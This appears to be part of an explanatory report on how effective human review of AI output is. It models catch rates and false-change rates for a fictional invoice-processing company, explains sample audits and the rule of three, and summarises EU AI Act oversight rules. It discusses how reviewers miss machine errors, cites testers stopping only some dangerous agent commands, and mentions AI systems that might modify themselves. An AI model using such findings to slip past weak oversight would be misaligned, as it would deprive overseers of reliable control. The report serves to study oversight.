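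The assumed figures for reviewers, 90% for the clinical audits and 80% for flagged benefit errors, are higher than most of the measured ones. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, people in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of unwanted actions, and radiologists given a wrong suggestion were still right 20% to 46% of the time. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but a company with no measurements of its own should also run its calculation with much lower values.

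In several cases, the workflow itself influenced the standard used to judge correctness. A sepsis alert can prompt the orders that later help a patient meet the definition of sepsis. Two of the three AI systems that wrote the reference answers for the clinical audits used models that were also being tested. By contrast, a missed breast cancer can cause symptoms regardless of the radiologist's or the software's assessment.

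### Completing the invoice calculation

The fictional company that receives 2,000 invoices a day can now combine its figures. Let *s* be the share of invoices that the service processes, *e* the machine's error rate, *c* the clerk's catch rate and *f* the false-change rate. Then

share of invoices that come out right = *s* × [(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *ec*]

Inside the brackets, the first term covers entries that the machine got right and the clerk left alone. The second covers entries that the machine got wrong and the clerk corrected. With a service reliability of 99.5%, a machine accuracy of 95%, a catch rate of 60% and a false-change rate of 1%, the result is

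0.995 × (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60) = 96.6%

On an average day, about 69 invoices fail. The service doesn't process 10 of them, the clerk approves 40 that the machine got wrong, and the clerk introduces errors into 19 that were right. Without the clerk, 94.5% of invoices would be correct, so review reduces failures by about 41 a day.

The 60% catch rate might be too high because the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. If the clerk catches only 26% of the machine's real errors, 94.9% of invoices come out right. The clerk then corrects about 26 invoices a day and makes errors in 19 that were right, for a net gain of seven.

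Ghanem's recommended comparison of miss rates would reveal this problem. Dividing the clerk's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on planted ones gives 74% / 40% = 1.85, whereas the ratio would be 1 if the clerk's misses were independent of the machine's errors. But a ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the clerk tends to miss the same things as the machine, because the planted errors may have been more obvious. Ghanem also wants a separate ratio for each type of error, since a reviewer may tend to miss the same things as the machine on one type but not on another.

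Now suppose the company buys a better model that is right 99% of the time, and the clerk, who encounters few errors any more, catches only 14% of them.

| Situation | Machine accuracy | Catch rate | Right without review | Right with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 95% | 60% | 94.5% | 96.6% |
| Planted errors were too easy | 95% | 26% | 94.5% | 94.9% |
| Better machine, equally good clerk | 99% | 60% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
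| Better machine, less attentive clerk | 99% | 14% | 98.5% | 97.7% |

In the last row, review lowers the result from 98.5% to 97.7%. The drop in attention is only part of the reason. Review would do slight harm even if the clerk still caught 60% of errors, as in the third row, because there are so few errors to correct that the clerk's own mistakes outnumber the corrections.

### When review helps

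Subtracting the result without review, *s*(1 − *e*), from the result with review leaves *s* × [*ce* − *f*(1 − *e*)]. Review therefore raises the share of correct invoices only if

*ce* > *f*(1 − *e*)

The catch rate times the machine's error rate must exceed the false-change rate times the share of entries the machine gets right. This is equivalent to the earlier rule that more than half of overrides must be correct.

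With a false-change rate of 1%, a clerk who is to remove more errors than they add must catch more than 19% of errors if the machine is wrong 5% of the time, more than 49% if it is wrong 2% of the time, and more than 99% if it is wrong 1% of the time. If the machine's error rate is much lower than 1%, even a clerk who catches every error will add more errors than they remove.

Gaube and colleagues consider human oversight effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a company has to measure both the catch rate and the false-change rate before it treats a person's approval as a safeguard. A clerk who catches 14% of a 99% accurate machine's errors helps only if they spoil fewer than three of the roughly 1,970 correct entries in a day.

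The company could also have the clerk review fewer invoices, using a confidence cutoff like the one in the clinical-audit study. Suppose the 200 invoices about which the new model is least confident contain ten of its 20 daily errors. The error rate in this group is 5%, so a clerk with a false-change rate of 1% needs to catch only slightly more than 19% of the errors to correct more than they introduce. The clerk would also have 144 seconds for each invoice instead of 14, which might improve both rates.

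Ghanem predicts that, at high volumes, people will catch more errors by auditing a sample of a machine's actions than by approving every one. The prediction applies to actions that the company has limited in advance and can reverse. Nobody has tested it directly.

### Obstacles to a single calculation

Each of the formula's four inputs has to be a share of invoices, so an AUROC, a 50% time horizon or a number of takeovers per mile can't go into it. Percentages may also need converting. If a model reads 99.9% of fields correctly and each invoice has 50 fields, only about 95% of invoices will be entirely right, assuming the errors are independent. The service figure depends on what counts as failure. If the software processes the ten delayed invoices later the same day, the company may not count them as failures, which would raise the original result from 96.6% to about 97%.

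Multiplying the machine's error rate by the catch rate is valid only if the catch rate applies to the errors the machine makes. A shared cause can violate this condition without warning. For example, if a configuration change cuts off every invoice after its first page and the clerk's screen shows the same shortened file, both will miss any total on page two. The bounds that hold under any dependence avoid this problem, but they may be too wide to support a decision.

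The inputs also affect one another. A manager who put the new model's 99% accuracy into the formula and left the catch rate at 60% would predict 98.1%, but in the example the catch rate falls to 14% and the result is 97.7%. That fall is only an illustration, but rarer errors did make people miss more in the visual-search experiments described earlier.

A share of correct invoices gives every failure the same weight. Pan and colleagues suggest a simple measure that takes severity into account:

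risk ≈ probability of a violation × average severity when one occurs

This can change the decision about review. The inattentive clerk in the last row of the table still saves money, not counting wages, if a machine error the clerk could have caught costs more than about seven times as much as an error the clerk introduces. But many small losses can have the same average as one disaster. Fifty wrong payments a day that cost €20 each and one wrong payment of €500,000 every 500 days both cost an average of €1,000 a day. Pan and colleagues say that agents' failures often follow the second pattern, with most harmless and a few catastrophic.

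Finally, evidence goes out of date when a component changes. If the company replaces the model, it needs to measure both the new model's accuracy and the clerk's catch rate again, even though the clerk and the job are the same. Pan and colleagues expect this problem to get worse if AI systems start to modify themselves. They would treat each modification that a system keeps like a repair to a machine, giving it a version number, testing it independently and comparing failures before and after.

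### One number, a profile or a written argument

The best argument for a single number is that people can act on it. A company can set a limit, compare this year with last year and stop using a system that fails. The 2025 law on food benefits uses the payment error rate this way. A single number works best when it measures something real, such as wrong payments or lost euros, and when the failures it combines are similarly serious. An average of several scores, like the overall reliability score of Rabanser and colleagues, is harder to defend because it depends on how someone chose to weight them.

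A single overall measure can improve even when the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. In the invoice example, the new model and the inattentive clerk get 97.7% of invoices right, compared with 96.6% before, and wrong payments fall from about 59 a day to 37. A profile that listed the catch rate and false-change rate separately would show that the clerk now causes 20 of those 37 wrong payments and corrects only three errors.

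Pan and colleagues propose a profile with six dimensions. Four are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which Rabanser and colleagues measured in agents. The other two are recoverability, which is whether people can detect, stop and reverse a failure, and governability, whether they can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time. For the invoice company, recoverability could include how long a wrong payment goes unnoticed and what share of the money comes back.

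A profile shows a company where to intervene, and it lets a hospital and an online shop weight the same results differently. But if one product has better consistency and another has better recoverability, the buyer still has to choose between them, and a seller can advertise whichever dimension looks best.

A written argument can include information that doesn't fit in a number or a profile. Pan and colleagues want engineers to write such an argument, which they call a reliability case, before giving a system more autonomy. It states the intended function, the operating conditions, the definition of failure, the metrics, the test data, the plan for monitoring, and the limits of the evidence, including what would make it out of date. Their example for self-driving tests in California specifies that a disengagement is not a crash.

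For the invoice company, such a document might claim that no more than 4% of invoices from existing suppliers go wrong, cite the audits that support the claim, and require new audits whenever the model, the prompt or the clerk's screen changes. But a persuasive author can make thin evidence sound adequate, for example by presenting a clerk's approval of every payment as a strong control without giving the catch rate. Pan and colleagues require measured results for the exact configuration in use, so a written case still needs numbers, ideally including a direct measurement of how often the finished work is wrong.

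### Auditing a random sample after review

The residual error rate is the share of cases still wrong after every check. The company can estimate it without knowing the separate rates by auditing a random sample of finished invoices. Like an outcome trial, the audit includes the effects of dependence between the machine and the clerk.

The sample should come from the list of invoices received, not the list of payments made, or it will leave out any invoices the service lost. It should also cover the whole period, since a sample from one Monday could miss a fault that began on Tuesday. The auditor works from the original document, without seeing the machine's values or the clerk's decision, and then compares their answer with what the company paid. An auditor who saw the approved amount first might agree with it, as the clerk did. A second person should settle any differences, because the auditor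 can be wrong.

If the auditor checks a random sample of 300 invoices and finds no errors, the company can state with 95% confidence that the residual error rate is at most about 1%. If 1% of all invoices were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher error rate would make that chance even smaller.

For a sample of *n* cases with no errors, the exact upper bound is the rate *p* that satisfies

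(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim that the error rate is at most 0.1%, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 invoices and find no errors. At five minutes per invoice, that would take 250 hours, compared with 25 hours for 300 invoices.

One error in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and nine errors, roughly what the original workflow would produce, raise it to about 5.2%. A sample of this size also can't reliably distinguish a clerk who catches 60% of errors from one who catches 26%, because it would contain about nine wrong payments with the first clerk and 14 with the second. The company would need about 900 invoices for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

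The audit measures the clerk's catch rate even less precisely, because only about 15 of the 300 invoices would contain a machine error. If the clerk had corrected nine of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 32% to 84%. Planted errors are therefore still useful for measuring the catch rate, and the audit is useful for checking whether the whole calculation is close to the truth.

Auditors also miss errors. If the auditor catches only 80% of wrong invoices, finding no errors in a sample of 300 supports an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.2% instead of 1%. A second auditor who checks only the invoices where the first disagreed with the payment would not find these missed errors, so the company also needs a second opinion on some invoices where the first auditor agreed with the payment.

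A simple random sample will probably contain few very large payments, where errors can do the most damage. The company can sample these payments more heavily and then weight the results to correct for this. Suppose 5% of invoices are above €10,000. The auditor checks 150 of these and finds six errors (4%), and checks 150 smaller ones and finds three (2%). The estimate for all invoices is 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.1%, not the 3% that comes from dividing nine errors by 300. Even this approach would probably miss a €500,000 mistake that happens once in 500 days. Reducing that risk requires controls such as a payment limit, not a larger sample.

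Model updates limit how much evidence the company can accumulate. If it audits 300 invoices a month for a year and finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 0.08% for all 3,600. But if the provider changed the model every month, that bound applies to the average of 12 versions. For the current version, the company has only the latest 300 invoices, which give a bound of 1%.

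### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets oversight and accuracy requirements for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. These include systems used in biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The invoice software would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that decided who receives public benefits probably would.

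The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The left column of the table summarizes five things that the people responsible for oversight must be able to do. The right column lists measures that Ghanem suggests for judging human review, each of which this report has matched to the most relevant requirement.

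| What Article 14 says overseers must be able to do | A possible measure |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Catch rate on seeded faults |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate |
| Interpret the output correctly | Share of decisions for which the reviewer had the evidence and the machine's uncertainty |
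| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Rate of disagreement when reviewers record their own judgment first |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Time taken to stop it in a drill |

Article 14 requires none of these measurements and sets no minimum catch rate. Its most specific rule concerns remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The article doesn't require anyone to check whether the two people tend to make the same mistakes.

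The rule on automation bias may also be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, points out that providers must enable awareness of the bias, and argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. A reviewer who knows about automation bias may still have only 14 seconds to check each invoice.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must declare in the instructions the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article sets no numerical target but directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The accompanying *Recital 74*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and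 the generally acknowledged state of the art. The declared accuracy describes the system, so an agency that bought it would still have to measure its own reviewers' performance and the errors that remained after their checks.

Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The requirements now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

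Technical standards could eventually make the requirements more specific. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonized standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications and help providers show that they comply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, which covers an organization's quality management system. A company could follow it without knowing its reviewers' catch rate. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a status sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed the standard on human oversight as still under development in July 2026. A draft on accuracy and robustness had closed for comment in January, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia.
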